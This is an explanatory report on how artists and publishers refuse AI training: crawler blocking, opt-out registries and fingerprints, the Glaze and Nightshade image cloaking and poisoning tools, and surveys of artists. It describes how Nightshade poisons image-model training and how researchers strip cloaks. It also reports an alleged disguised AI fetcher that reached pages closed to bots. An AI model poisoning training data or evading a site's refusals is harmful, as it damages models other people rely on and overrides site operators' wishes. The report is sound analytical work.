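A dispute in August 2025 showed how hard it can be to identify a crawler. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around sites' refusals. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed, disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came from a program that posed as Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its IP address. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

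Perplexity replied that it fetched pages only when users asked, and that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of Browserbase, whose cloud browsers it used occasionally. If so, Cloudflare overstated the scale. But in Cloudflare's test, Perplexity's product still obtained pages that were closed to all bots, and it makes little difference to a site operator whether Perplexity or a supplier disguised the requests.

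Cloudflare could identify that program because it sees traffic to millions of sites and could run its own experiment. A single newspaper would see only a few Chrome browsers at different addresses, as Search Engine World did with Grok. Perplexity's Comet browser is even harder to detect. TollBit found that it appears to fetch pages from the user's own computer, with the user's address and browser name, so blocking that address would also block the reader.

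Stricter tests catch more bots, but they also annoy or exclude people, and some scraping services can solve them. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, told Digiday that most sites can afford only one security provider, while an AI company can switch between dozens of scraping tools. Blocking therefore works best against companies that identify their crawlers honestly, many of which would have followed a robots.txt rule anyway. It adds control over openly identified bots whose operators claim an exemption from such rules, such as ChatGPT-User, and over cheap, poorly disguised scrapers.

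A block also protects only the server where it is installed. The operators of aggregators, social platforms and wallpaper sites decide whether crawlers can take the copies hosted there.

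## Registries and labels that follow the work

The photographer who opted out on their own site needs a refusal that also covers the copies strangers have reposted. They can put a label inside the image file, so that copies carry it unless someone removes it, or enter the picture in a do-not-train registry. A registry can identify works by web address, by an assigned number such as a book's ISBN, or by a content fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the work. A copy on a wallpaper site has a new address and usually no label or number, so a developer would need a fingerprint to recognise it.

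### Spawning and Have I Been Trained

LAION-5B holds only links, so nobody can see its images without following them, as Spawning points out. In September 2022 the company launched Have I Been Trained, a website that let artists search the dataset and see the images. The illustrator could type in a name or upload the lighthouse picture, then mark any result to keep out of future training. People with their own websites could register a whole domain, and a browser extension let them register pictures they found elsewhere.

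Spawning collected these choices in its Do Not Train registry. Before downloading a dataset, a developer could send the registry the dataset's links and get back the ones to skip. Spawning also designed ai.txt, a file site operators could use to allow or refuse training on a domain's text or media. Spawning's free software checked both the registry and ai.txt during downloading.

Stability AI said in December 2022 that it would honour the registry when training Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out images, most of them through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock rather than from individual artists. The advocacy group TCAI reports that Hugging Face also agreed to honour the registry. But Hugging Face mainly hosts datasets and models that other people upload. It could show users how many of a dataset's links were in the registry, but the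 people training on the dataset decided whether to skip them.

The registry listed web addresses, so a photographer had to register each reposted copy separately. Have I Been Trained made that easier by finding similar pictures, but only in the datasets it indexed.

Spawning seems to have stopped operating in summer 2025. Keller's *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) lists the registry and ai.txt as discontinued, but calls the company's closure only "apparent". The online catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* dates a new Have I Been Trained feature to 14 September 2025, which suggests that some work continued after the summer, but it also describes the public site as under maintenance. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), from the German technology association Bitkom, also mentions outages. Whatever the exact date, developers can no longer rely on the registry.

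The newspaper's robots.txt rule stays in force as long as the newspaper keeps its site running, but the illustrator's entry in Spawning's registry depended on the start-up staying in business.

### OpenAI, SoundExchange and Common Crawl

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool called Media Manager, which would let creators and rightsholders tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI planned for it to recognise text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared, which would have helped the photographer directly. The company aimed to have the tool ready by 2025, missed that date and does not appear to have released it since. The shared training token that OpenAI backed in October 2026 is much simpler and applies only to the site that posts it.

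The music industry can build on records it already keeps. SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital plays of recordings in the United States, announced plans in 2024 for a registry in which rightsholders could say whether developers may train on their recordings. The industry gives each recording a code, the ISRC, that developers could look up. SoundExchange already pays many of these rightsholders, so it is more likely to notice a false claim than the operator of a website where anyone can submit one. However, the code is not part of the sound, so a fan's video with the song in the background has no ISRC, and a developer would need audio matching to identify the recording.

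Common Crawl took a different approach in September 2025, when it published every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl (2025) explains that many users of its archives did not know about these requests. A developer building a dataset from the 2019 archive can now remove publishers who objected years later. One copy of the announcement is marked obsolete, but Common Crawl's website still linked to the list in September 2026. The list covers only publishers that sent a legal request, and it doesn't help with the aggregator's copies.

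### Labels inside the file

Image files have room for metadata, which is text about the picture that viewers don't normally see. Photo agencies have long recorded captions and credits there using a standard from the IPTC, a news industry body, and since 2023 the standard has included a field for stating whether data mining is allowed. C2PA is a newer standard for keeping a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. A related group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), defines the training preference that a creator can add to that record. Publishers, mainly French ones, developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) to reserve text and data mining rights under EU copyright law.

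| Label | Where it is | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IPTC data mining field | In the image's metadata | All data mining, all AI training, or only generative AI training |
| CAWG preference | In a signed C2PA record | Data mining, AI training, generative AI training or use as input to a model, each separately |
| TDMRep | On a website or in its server's responses, and in some e-book and PDF files | Text and data mining as a whole |

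If the illustrator fills in the IPTC field and posts the lighthouse illustration on the social platform, the label will often disappear within seconds. The platform's software makes smaller, compressed versions for different screens and may save them as new files without the metadata. Omitting the metadata saves space and protects privacy, since phone photos can record where someone took them. A screenshot also loses the label, because it copies only what is on the screen.

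*Copyright & AI*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that making labels persist would require a disruptive overhaul of the web. That seems too strong, since a platform could change its image software to delete the location and keep the field about training. But every platform would have to make that change, and the developer would have to read the label before its own software resized the picture.

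Few people use these labels so far. Bitkom, whose members include AI companies, puts reported use of TDMRep below 3% and counts fewer than 50 images signed with a C2PA training preference. Creators have little reason to add a label that developers don't read, yet developers sometimes cite figures like these to justify not supporting one.

CCIA also worries about contradictory signals. A site might use TDMRep to refuse all mining while its robots.txt file allows GPTBot. The two can be compatible, because robots.txt covers fetching and TDMRep covers what happens afterwards, but a developer can't be sure the operator meant to allow one and refuse the other.

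A signature can show that a particular person or camera signed the lighthouse file, but not that the signer owns the copyright. Labels that identify the signer can also be dangerous. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, C2PA deliberately left out identity features after human rights groups warned that such features could endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents.

### How a fingerprint recognises a copy

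Fingerprints avoid the stripping problem because nobody has to attach anything to the file. The main open standard is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became an ISO standard in 2024. Anyone with a copy of a work can compute its code using free software.

The software shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, measures broad patterns of light and dark, and keeps 64 of the coarsest measurements. It writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. A compressed copy of the lighthouse might differ from the original in two of those bits, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half. The developer chooses how many differences still count as a match.

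This is only one layer of ISCC. *TDM registry*, a personal commentary on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, describes others, which are based on a file's descriptive metadata, raw bytes, meaning and exact contents. The exact-contents layer changes if someone alters a single byte, so it can confirm that two files are identical but can't find an edited copy.

The fingerprint comes from the picture, so identical copies share it, but a large enough edit changes it. Matching should still work after a change of file format, compression or a slight crop. It will be less reliable if someone places the lighthouse in a corner of a collage. The commentary compares the code to DNA and claims that copying or reformatting can't alter it, which is true of identical copies but goes too far for edited ones.

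### The European Commission's registry study

The European Commission wanted to know whether fingerprints could support an EU registry of opt-outs. It awarded the contract for a feasibility study in April 2025, according to its *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), and published the result in July 2026. The researchers used desk research, interviews, a survey and a workshop, and concluded that a registry was feasible and could be useful alongside existing methods.

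Under their design, the illustrator would register the lighthouse picture by computing its ISCC, creating a record and stating the opt-out. The ISCC software can run in a browser, so the illustrator would not have to upload the picture. A developer that later found a copy would compute the copy's code and check the registry for a matching work with an opt-out. Publishers and agencies could register their catalogues in bulk, while individuals could fill in a form. Existing identifiers such as ISBNs would stay in use, and the ISCC would cover works that don't have one.

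The registry could also list whole websites. A developer would check the list before crawling and skip those sites, without using fingerprints. For the newspaper, this would work much like robots.txt.

Fingerprints would help the photographer most, because one record could cover every copy that the software recognises. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that in the UK, where the government considered a do-not-train registry, many people objected that individuals could not opt out across every platform and copy. A fingerprint registry reduces the work of opting out each copy, though an illustrator with 2,000 pictures still needs 2,000 records. It also lets people change their minds by editing the record instead of tracking down files they have already released, but the change can affect only later lookups.

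The tender was for a study of a "central registry", but the researchers recommended something less centralised. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) describes a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. A photographers' association could keep its members' records and a book publishers' body could keep others, but a developer would send all its queries to one place. The researchers recommend testing this in a pilot before any wider rollout. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* reports that the Commission will consider its next steps, but the Commission has not committed to building the registry.

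CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot registry of public-domain and openly licensed works, gives some idea of how this could work. It had 6.6 million verified declarations by October 2026, and *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) describes it as the largest known public registry built on the ISCC. Keller and Posth helped run the project, and Posth's company, Liccium, develops an opt-out tool based on the same code, so they have a stake in the project's success. Still, the pilot passed its target of five million works in 18 months.

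The hardest part of running an opt-out registry is handling refusals from the millions of individual creators who might register them. CommonsDB does not test this, because many of its records concern works that museums and archives have already catalogued. It also doesn't show whether AI developers would look up every file in a training set.

The registry described in the Commission's study would not store works, run a market for licences or decide who owns a work. Keller and Posth add that the study did not settle who should govern the system. They propose that the EU Intellectual Property Office certify the separate registries and combine their records. Creative Commons, best known for licences that let people share their work freely, also calls for an EU opt-out registry and a common standard in *Key Issues* (2026).

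### What matching would catch and miss

As a hypothetical example, suppose the photographer registers a picture that strangers have reposted ten times, and a developer's matching system finds each copy with 90% probability, independently of the others. The developer would catch nine copies on average, but the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About two times in three, at least one copy would stay in the dataset.

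Developers could improve on this by dropping a whole group of nearly identical files whenever one of them matches the registry. They already group such files to remove duplicates, so this would mean changing the order of those steps. A single match could then remove all ten copies. The improvement might be smaller in practice, since a copy altered enough to escape the registry could also escape the grouping.

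The software can also wrongly match images that nobody opted out. If it does this for one image in a million, a dataset of 5 billion images loses 5,000. The developer would hardly notice a loss of that size, and could recheck all the matches with slower, more accurate software.

The error rate per image would rise as the registry grew, however, because the software would compare each image with more entries. With a million entries, an error rate of one in a million per image requires about one in a trillion per comparison. With 100 million entries and the same accuracy per comparison, the dataset would lose about 500,000 images by mistake.

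Bitkom objects that the ISCC's method is outdated and often gives different works similar codes. Its paper gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. Its stronger objection is that nobody has clearly defined what counts as a match. A developer that accepts more differing bits will find more of the photographer's copies but also mistakenly exclude more unrelated pictures. If each company sets its own limit, the same registry entry will protect a picture from one model and not from another. A pilot could measure missed copies and false matches on real files, and its organizers could then recommend one limit for everyone.

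### False claims, cost and compliance

In its response to the consultation on opt-out protocols, published six months before the Commission's study, Bitkom complained that Spawning's registry did not check identity or ownership, so anyone could register someone else's work. A false refusal would keep a willing illustrator's pictures out of training. A false permission would be worse, because the operator of the wallpaper site could declare the photographer's picture free to use. A registry that accepts only refusals avoids false permissions, but CommonsDB has to deal with them because its records show what people may reuse.

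Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* explains that CommonsDB requires each declaration to carry a digital signature tied to a web domain. The signature makes a false claim easier to trace, but it doesn't prove ownership, and many creators have no domain. The project's strategy paper, quoted in Downes's *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (2026), concedes that "Identity is the hard part" and that few of the relevant institutions have suitable credentials. Individual photographers are likely to find proving their identity even harder.

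The study's design partly answers this objection. Industry bodies that already know their members could check claims before registering them, and the study describes procedures for disputes and redress. But the registry would not rule on ownership, so two people who both claimed the lighthouse would have to settle their dispute elsewhere. In the meantime, a developer could leave out any work with a disputed refusal.

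Bitkom also considered Spawning's registry too slow for web-scale datasets and vulnerable because it depended on one service. The study proposes automated bulk lookups and spreading registration across several organisations. The central search tool could still fail, but developers could keep working during an outage if they were allowed to download a recent copy of the records.

In *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM, which represents academic publishers, expects the registry to be expensive to build and maintain. The study includes indicative cost scenarios, but the actual cost would depend heavily on how much work the registry did to check identities and disputes.

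Computing the fingerprints probably costs less. If each picture took a hundredth of a second, 5 billion pictures would take about 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores. Searching a large registry for near matches and processing video would add to that, but developers of large models already run much heavier filtering. Registration has to be cheap too, because an illustrator who must pay for each picture will register only a few.

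STM also objects that a registry would not ensure that AI companies comply. The study does not fully answer this. EU law already requires developers to respect valid reservations, and a registry would make it harder for them to claim that they couldn't find one. Developers would still have to repeat the lookup before each training run to catch new refusals. The registry's logs could show that a developer had looked up the lighthouse picture, but not that it then excluded it from training.

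## Image cloaking and poisoning tools

Every refusal described so far, except a block on the portfolio's own server, depends on someone else's cooperation. With Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, the illustrator can instead alter the lighthouse picture itself before posting it. Glaze cloaks the picture to make its style harder for models to learn, and Nightshade poisons it to damage models that train on it. Reposted copies keep the alteration, so it can still work on sites the illustrator doesn't know about.

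### How a small change moves an image's features

An image generator's feature extractor turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features, that capture its objects, colours, layout and style. During training, the generator learns which features go with which captions. When someone types a prompt, the generator produces features that match it, and a decoder turns them into an image.

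Two pictures can look the same to a person and still have very different features. As a simplified example, suppose one feature is a weighted sum of all the colour values in a 512-by-512-pixel picture, with weights of similar size. There are 786,432 such values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and nobody would notice if every value went up or down by one. If these changes are random, their effects on the feature mostly cancel. If each change is chosen to raise the feature, the effects add up, and the feature moves nearly 900 times as far as it typically would with random changes (the square root of 786,432 is about 887).

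Real extractors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but software can calculate which way to nudge each value, make a small change, and repeat the process hundreds of times.

### Glaze

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an existing model such as Stable Diffusion on one artist's work to imitate their style. As few as 20 pictures are enough, and the training took about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Copyright gives artists little help because it protects particular works, not styles.

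For the lighthouse picture, Glaze works in three steps:

1. It chooses a target style. It averages the features of the illustrator's works, does the same for a large set of known styles, and measures how far each style is from the illustrator's. It then picks at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance, so that the target is clearly different.
2. It uses an image model to repaint the lighthouse in the target style, for instance as a Van Gogh oil painting, while keeping the same scene.
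3. It searches for a small change to the original that gives it features like those of the repainted version.

The last step solves this problem:

```
minimise    distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) )
subject to  |δ| < p
```

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, Φ is the feature extractor, and Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in target style T. The limit on how visible the change may be is p, measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. The original and repainted pictures show the same scene, so their features differ mainly in style, and Glaze can use the small permitted change to shift the style features.

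The illustrator posts the original picture with slight pixel changes, computed from a copy repainted in another style, and never publishes the repainted copy. A model fine-tuned on such pictures associates the illustrator's name with a blend of the two styles.

Glaze's developers surveyed 1,156 artists to evaluate the tool. They fine-tuned models on works by four living artists and 195 historical ones, then showed respondents original works beside imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. In the tests with Stable Diffusion and the living artists' work, respondents rated the protection successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the works had no cloak. More than 92% of respondents were willing to post pictures cloaked at p = 0.05, where p limits how much the cloak can alter the image. Almost a third would accept p = 0.2, at which the changes are plainly visible.

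In a follow-up with 151 of the artists, 87.2% still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of the mimic's training pictures were cloaked. The rate stayed above 85% when the mimic tried to remove the cloaks with noise or compression.

The team recruited respondents through artists' professional networks, and many of them probably hoped the tool would work. The team also chose the fine-tuning settings, which turned out to affect the results.

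Glaze is designed for cases where most of the pictures someone uses to mimic an artist's style are cloaked, not for interfering with the training of a large general model. A single cloaked picture among billions would have almost no effect on such a model, and the developer would still have used the picture.

### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to poison large image models. Even 1% of such a model's training data would be millions of pictures, but each word appears with relatively few of them. In a 600-million-picture subset of LAION-5B, over 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions. To corrupt what a model learns about a single word, an attacker has to outweigh only the pictures that go with that word and with related words.

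Suppose the word is "dog" and the wrong concept is "cat". Nightshade uses an image model to generate typical pictures of cats. It then takes real photographs of dogs and changes each one slightly, as Glaze would, until its features resemble those of a cat picture. People still see a dog, and the caption correctly describes one, so neither the photograph nor the caption looks suspicious. But a model trained on these photographs learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

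The team trained one small model from scratch and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. It judged the results with an automatic classifier and 185 human raters. Fifty poisoned pictures made the models draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and about 100 were enough for a reliable attack. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". When the team poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 pictures each, the model became bad at drawing almost anything.

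These numbers are low partly because the updates were small. Those 250 attacks put 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside about 100,000 ordinary ones. For the model trained from scratch, the team found a successful attack needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones related to the concept. The existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2% ratio holds at that scale, poisoning one concept in a large model trained from scratch would take nearly 20,000 pictures. Artists could reach that number only by coordinating, which the team suggests they do.

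### Tests by other researchers

IMPRESS, the first published method for removing Glaze's changes, appeared in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reran IMPRESS with its authors' code and reported several limitations.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) presented a stronger challenge in June 2024 with *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on work by ten artists, five of them living. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each artist, with and without first processing the pictures in widely available software. Online workers compared the resulting images with those from models trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Each artist's score combined judgments on ten prompts, with five workers per comparison.

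Workers would prefer the imitation trained on protected art about half the time if a tool had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the best single removal method, the median was above 40% against all three tools. Even without any attempt to remove Glaze, the figure was 30%, although the researchers calculate that the original evaluation implied at most 10%. They attribute this gap mainly to small differences in how they ran the fine-tuning, which artists cannot control.

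The conclusion in the paper's title seems right, but a median of 40% means the tools still have a small effect. Hönig and colleagues removed that effect by trying four methods and keeping the best result for each prompt. This gave the imitation four attempts and the baseline only one, though a real mimic could do the same. The sample of ten artists is also small, and the raters were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

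The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said the processing also destroys part of the artist's work, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast pictures. It then released version 2.1, designed to resist the attack.

Detection has improved too. Anyone can run these tools on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to learn to recognise the changes and remove them. In its developers' tests, it identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms on ordinary ones. It also worked against Glaze.

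Software can easily detect the changes these tools make to a picture, even though people can hardly see them. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that both tools make regular, structured changes that follow the content of the picture, unlike random noise. The changes are therefore hard to see, but they give a detector a pattern to learn. Applying both tools to one picture, as an illustrator might for extra protection, made the pattern easier to detect.

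By 2026, removal no longer required a specialised method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models against six kinds of protection, including Mist and several watermarks. These models outperformed purpose-built methods such as LightShed, and larger, more advanced models removed more of the protection. They also removed protections that the researchers had designed with this attack in mind. The researchers didn't test Glaze in the style experiments, but it makes the same general type of change to images as Mist.

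In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) ask what such averages mean for a single picture. They applied six protection methods, again without Glaze, to 300 artworks. A picture passed if its protection reached a level at which human raters judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or become unusable. When every picture received the same method at the same strength, with a moderate limit on visible change, 17.8% failed on one measure of style, including almost half of the quarter that were hardest to protect.

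The team also built a program, PATINA, that predicts how well each picture can be protected and chooses a method and strength for it. This cut the failures to 3.8%. But when a mimic used the removal method that had worked best for Hönig's team, only about half of the pictures passed, even with the best single method applied to all of them at full strength. PATINA can at least warn artists which pictures are likely to fail, so they can decide whether to post them.

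In its own tests, *BlurGuard* (2025) beat rival methods on nearly all measures after seven kinds of attempted removal, including on newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, it protects pictures from unwanted AI editing, not from training. *VETO* (2026) describes a cloak for current editing models and reports that the cloak, like earlier ones, is sensitive to image processing.

The models have also changed, and many now use an architecture called a diffusion transformer. *Copying As Defense* (2026) notes that researchers didn't design the earlier protections for this architecture, though artists can still apply them. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over. Most of the evidence on cloaking against style mimicry, favourable or not, comes from versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old.

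### A published picture cannot be updated

The illustrator has to choose a cloak before posting the lighthouse picture, while a mimic can download the picture and wait for better removal software. If the illustrator used Glaze 1.1 in 2023, they can apply a newer version today and replace the file on their portfolio. Anyone who then downloads it from there, including through an old LAION link, will get the stronger cloak. But the wallpaper site and any developer that already has the picture will still have the 2023 version, or an uncloaked one if their copy is from before 2023.

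A mimic can also see at once whether the imitation looks right and try something else if it doesn't, but the illustrator would have to train a model on the cloaked picture to find out whether the cloak works. Even then, the result would apply only to that model and those settings.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that an unreliable tool can be worse than none, because artists who trust it may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team disagrees, comparing its tool to antivirus software, which is useful even though new attacks keep appearing. The team expects artists to update the program and cloak their pictures again.

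An antivirus update protects the user's computer, including the old files on it, but a Glaze update can't protect copies already on other people's computers. Temporary protection still has some value. In the Glaze team's survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about someone stealing an old style. The harm from false confidence depends on what artists would do without the tool. Over 95% of respondents posted their work online, and about half of these had cut back or expected to because of AI. The warning that protection may not last matters most to that half, since the others would have posted anyway.

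Glaze's developers say on its website that the tool is not a permanent solution. They hope it will protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take effect.

### Raising the cost of training without permission

Nightshade's developers make a different argument, which doesn't depend on protecting any particular picture. Large companies have promised to follow robots.txt, they write, but smaller ones have little reason to, and outsiders can't check. If enough pictures on the web are poisoned, an AI developer that collects them indiscriminately risks ruining its model and having to go back to an earlier version, which makes paying for a licence more attractive.

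They add that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because developers would leave out the poisoned pictures they found. The poison would then work as a "do-not-train" filter.

LightShed weakens the argument that poisoning deters developers from using protected pictures, because a developer that can restore a picture has no need to leave it out. Poisoning might still deter developers who don't check their images, who are presumably also the most likely to ignore robots.txt. A careful developer would need to add one more automatic check on each picture. Image datasets already go through several, such as LAION's comparison of every picture with its caption.

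Nightshade's deterrent effect in practice is unknown. The team tested it on models they trained or updated themselves and did not report damage to any commercial model. A successful attack would affect everyone who used the model, including people who had no part in collecting the pictures.

Foerster's team also says it wants better protection for artists. It shares LightShed's code only on request and for research, and Foerster told the University of Cambridge, "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk". Keeping the code private probably won't protect artists for long, given what Pleimling and colleagues achieved with ordinary editing models.

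### Time, visible marks and other media

Many artists have adopted these tools. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and Glaze had 740,000 in about three months. By 2025 the two had over 8.8 million downloads combined, according to the LightShed project page. The number of artists is probably much smaller, since one person may download every new version. Both tools are still available, and Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 for Windows with support for newer graphics cards.

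Both programs need a fair amount of computing power. In the original tests, Glaze took 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, an illustrator with 2,000 pictures would need 40 hours with the card or about ten days without it. Nightshade took 94 seconds per picture on a similar card.

After the release, the developers learned that many artists work mainly on mobile devices. They now use research grants to run WebGlaze, a free service that cloaks pictures on rented servers. Artists need an invitation, which the team gives to any human artist who doesn't use generative AI.

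Glaze's changes are most visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. They are also easiest to remove from this kind of art, so a cartoonist gets more visible damage and less protection than a painter of rough, textured oils. Glaze protects popular anime styles even less, because large models have already been trained on them and a mimic may not need the artist's pictures.

The level of visible change that artists accepted in 2023 may also be too low. Kang and colleagues, who also used LPIPS, found that with a single method and strength, the average change had to reach 0.225 before 90% of pictures passed one measure of style. PATINA reached the same pass rate at 0.11. Both figures are well above the 0.05 that Glaze's respondents were comfortable with, although the methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

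The newspaper can't use any of these tools on the bridge article. A picture contains hundreds of thousands of values that can change slightly without anyone noticing, but changing a letter in a text misspells a word, and changing a word may alter the meaning. The nearest equivalent for text may be ShieldFont, which Foley (2026) describes in *This free font "poisons" AI* as a free typeface that pollutes unauthorised AI training. Crawlers normally save a page's characters and not their appearance, so a font can interfere with that copy only if the page stores different characters from the ones readers see. Such a page would probably also confuse screen readers and search engines, which is a serious drawback for a newspaper.

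Sound and video have more room for hidden changes. Pleimling and colleagues list research on protecting both, and some on protecting text. None of it seems to have reached nearly as many creators as Glaze has. Hönig and colleagues expect audio and video protections to share the weakness of the image tools, since a musician who releases an altered recording can't update the copies either.

### Resistance without terms

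The main weakness of an opt-out is that a developer can ignore it. Glaze and Nightshade avoid this weakness because they don't depend on the developer's cooperation. But refusing consent involves telling someone that they may not do something, and these tools alter images in ways people aren't meant to notice, so using them doesn't by itself communicate a refusal.

A developer that wants to respect every artist's wishes could still train in good faith on the cloaked lighthouse from the wallpaper site, because the picture has no label, no registry entry and no visible sign that the illustrator objects. The developer could run a detector such as LightShed over its whole dataset and leave out any flagged images, but no developer has a duty to do this. It would also have to guess what the cloak means. An illustrator who uses Glaze may object to all AI training, or only to people who copy their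 style, or may just want to be paid.

A cloak is unlikely to count as a refusal in law. In the EU, a reservation of rights has to be express, and an invisible change to a picture's features is not an express statement. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion would forbid developers to bypass technical protection when they collect training data. An artist could argue that removing a cloak is such a bypass, but a developer could answer that a cloak doesn't restrict access to a picture that anyone can open. An illustrator who wants legal protection should therefore combine a cloak with a robots.txt rule or a label, so that developers can find a stated refusal.

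A cloak interferes with training regardless of who the developer is or how they plan to use the image, so it affects a research project that the illustrator would have welcomed as much as a hobbyist's imitation. Illustrators who change their minds can't remove the cloak from copies already in circulation, but they can keep the clean original and give it to anyone they choose. A developer that wants an undamaged file then has a reason to ask for permission, provided that asking is easier than removing the cloak.

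## Who can opt out, and what refusing costs

A real choice requires reasonably easy means of refusing, without heavy loss for doing so. Illustrators mostly lack the means. They can cloak a picture without anyone's help, but they need access to the website's settings to put a refusal in robots.txt. Site operators such as newspapers have that access, but may lose visitors by refusing.

### What artists know about robots.txt

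In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues studied the tools available to artists and surveyed 203 people who share their art online. About two-thirds considered themselves professional artists, and 87% made money from their art.

Over 97% of the artists wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After a short explanation, almost all of those 119 artists understood the basic idea, and three-quarters said they would be likely to use robots.txt.

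Only 38 respondents had both heard of robots.txt and kept a personal website, and 27 of them had never used the file there. Their most common reason was that they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file. Only 11 people, about 5% of everyone surveyed, had knowingly used robots.txt on their own site.

The sample probably overstates the demand. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks, and two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, helped develop Glaze. About 120 respondents used Glaze, so they had already made some effort to resist AI training. Artists outside those networks may care less about crawlers and may well know even less about robots.txt.

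Of the respondents who had just learned about robots.txt, 77% were sceptical that AI companies would respect it. The team tested whether AI crawlers followed robots.txt by setting up two websites, one that disallowed all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the team. Seven followed the rules, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but did not follow it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it.

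The researchers then asked AI assistants to open the sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants obeyed robots.txt. The team also tested 23 outside crawlers that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one fetched it and obeyed. The artists were therefore too pessimistic about the best-known training crawlers, but roughly right about these smaller fetchers. Many crawlers on the team's list never visited the sites, so their behaviour remains unknown.

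### What website hosts allow

Most artists with a website use a hosting service, which lets them arrange pages and upload pictures while the company runs the server and handles everything else. Liu and colleagues collected 1,182 artists' sites from the member directories of two American associations, one for concept artists and one for animators. They opened accounts with the most popular hosts to see what a customer could change.

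| Host | What the artist could change in robots.txt | Artists' sites refusing AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | One button that refuses AI crawlers | 17% |
| Wix (paid) | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | A setting that refuses search engines | 0% |
| ArtStation, Shopify, Wix (free) | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | 100% |

Wix gave its paying customers the most control by letting them edit their robots.txt file, but none of them had done so. The researchers tried editing the file and found the interface confusing. Squarespace's opt-out button was easy to use, but only 49 of 293 artists had pressed it. Carbonmade opted all its customers out of crawling by GPTBot and CCBot.

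These differences are too large to reflect what each host's customers wanted, and the host's default and the design of its settings mattered far more. Squarespace's 17% is far below the 75% of newly informed respondents who said they would probably use robots.txt. Part of that gap comes from comparing different groups, since the survey reached many Glaze users. Many Squarespace customers had also probably never noticed the button. Those who did read that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", with no mention of robots.txt or of crawlers that ignore it.

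Carbonmade blocked AI crawlers by default, which protected artists who had never heard of them. But artists who wanted their work to appear in AI products couldn't change the setting. Like a host that allows crawlers on every site, Carbonmade made the decision without asking its customers.

The table doesn't include blocking at the server. ArtStation made all automated visitors pass a test, and Weebly blocked ClaudeBot and Bytespider, although neither company's robots.txt file disallowed them. The measurements date from about 2024, and hosts can change these settings at any time.

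### Settings and terms on platforms

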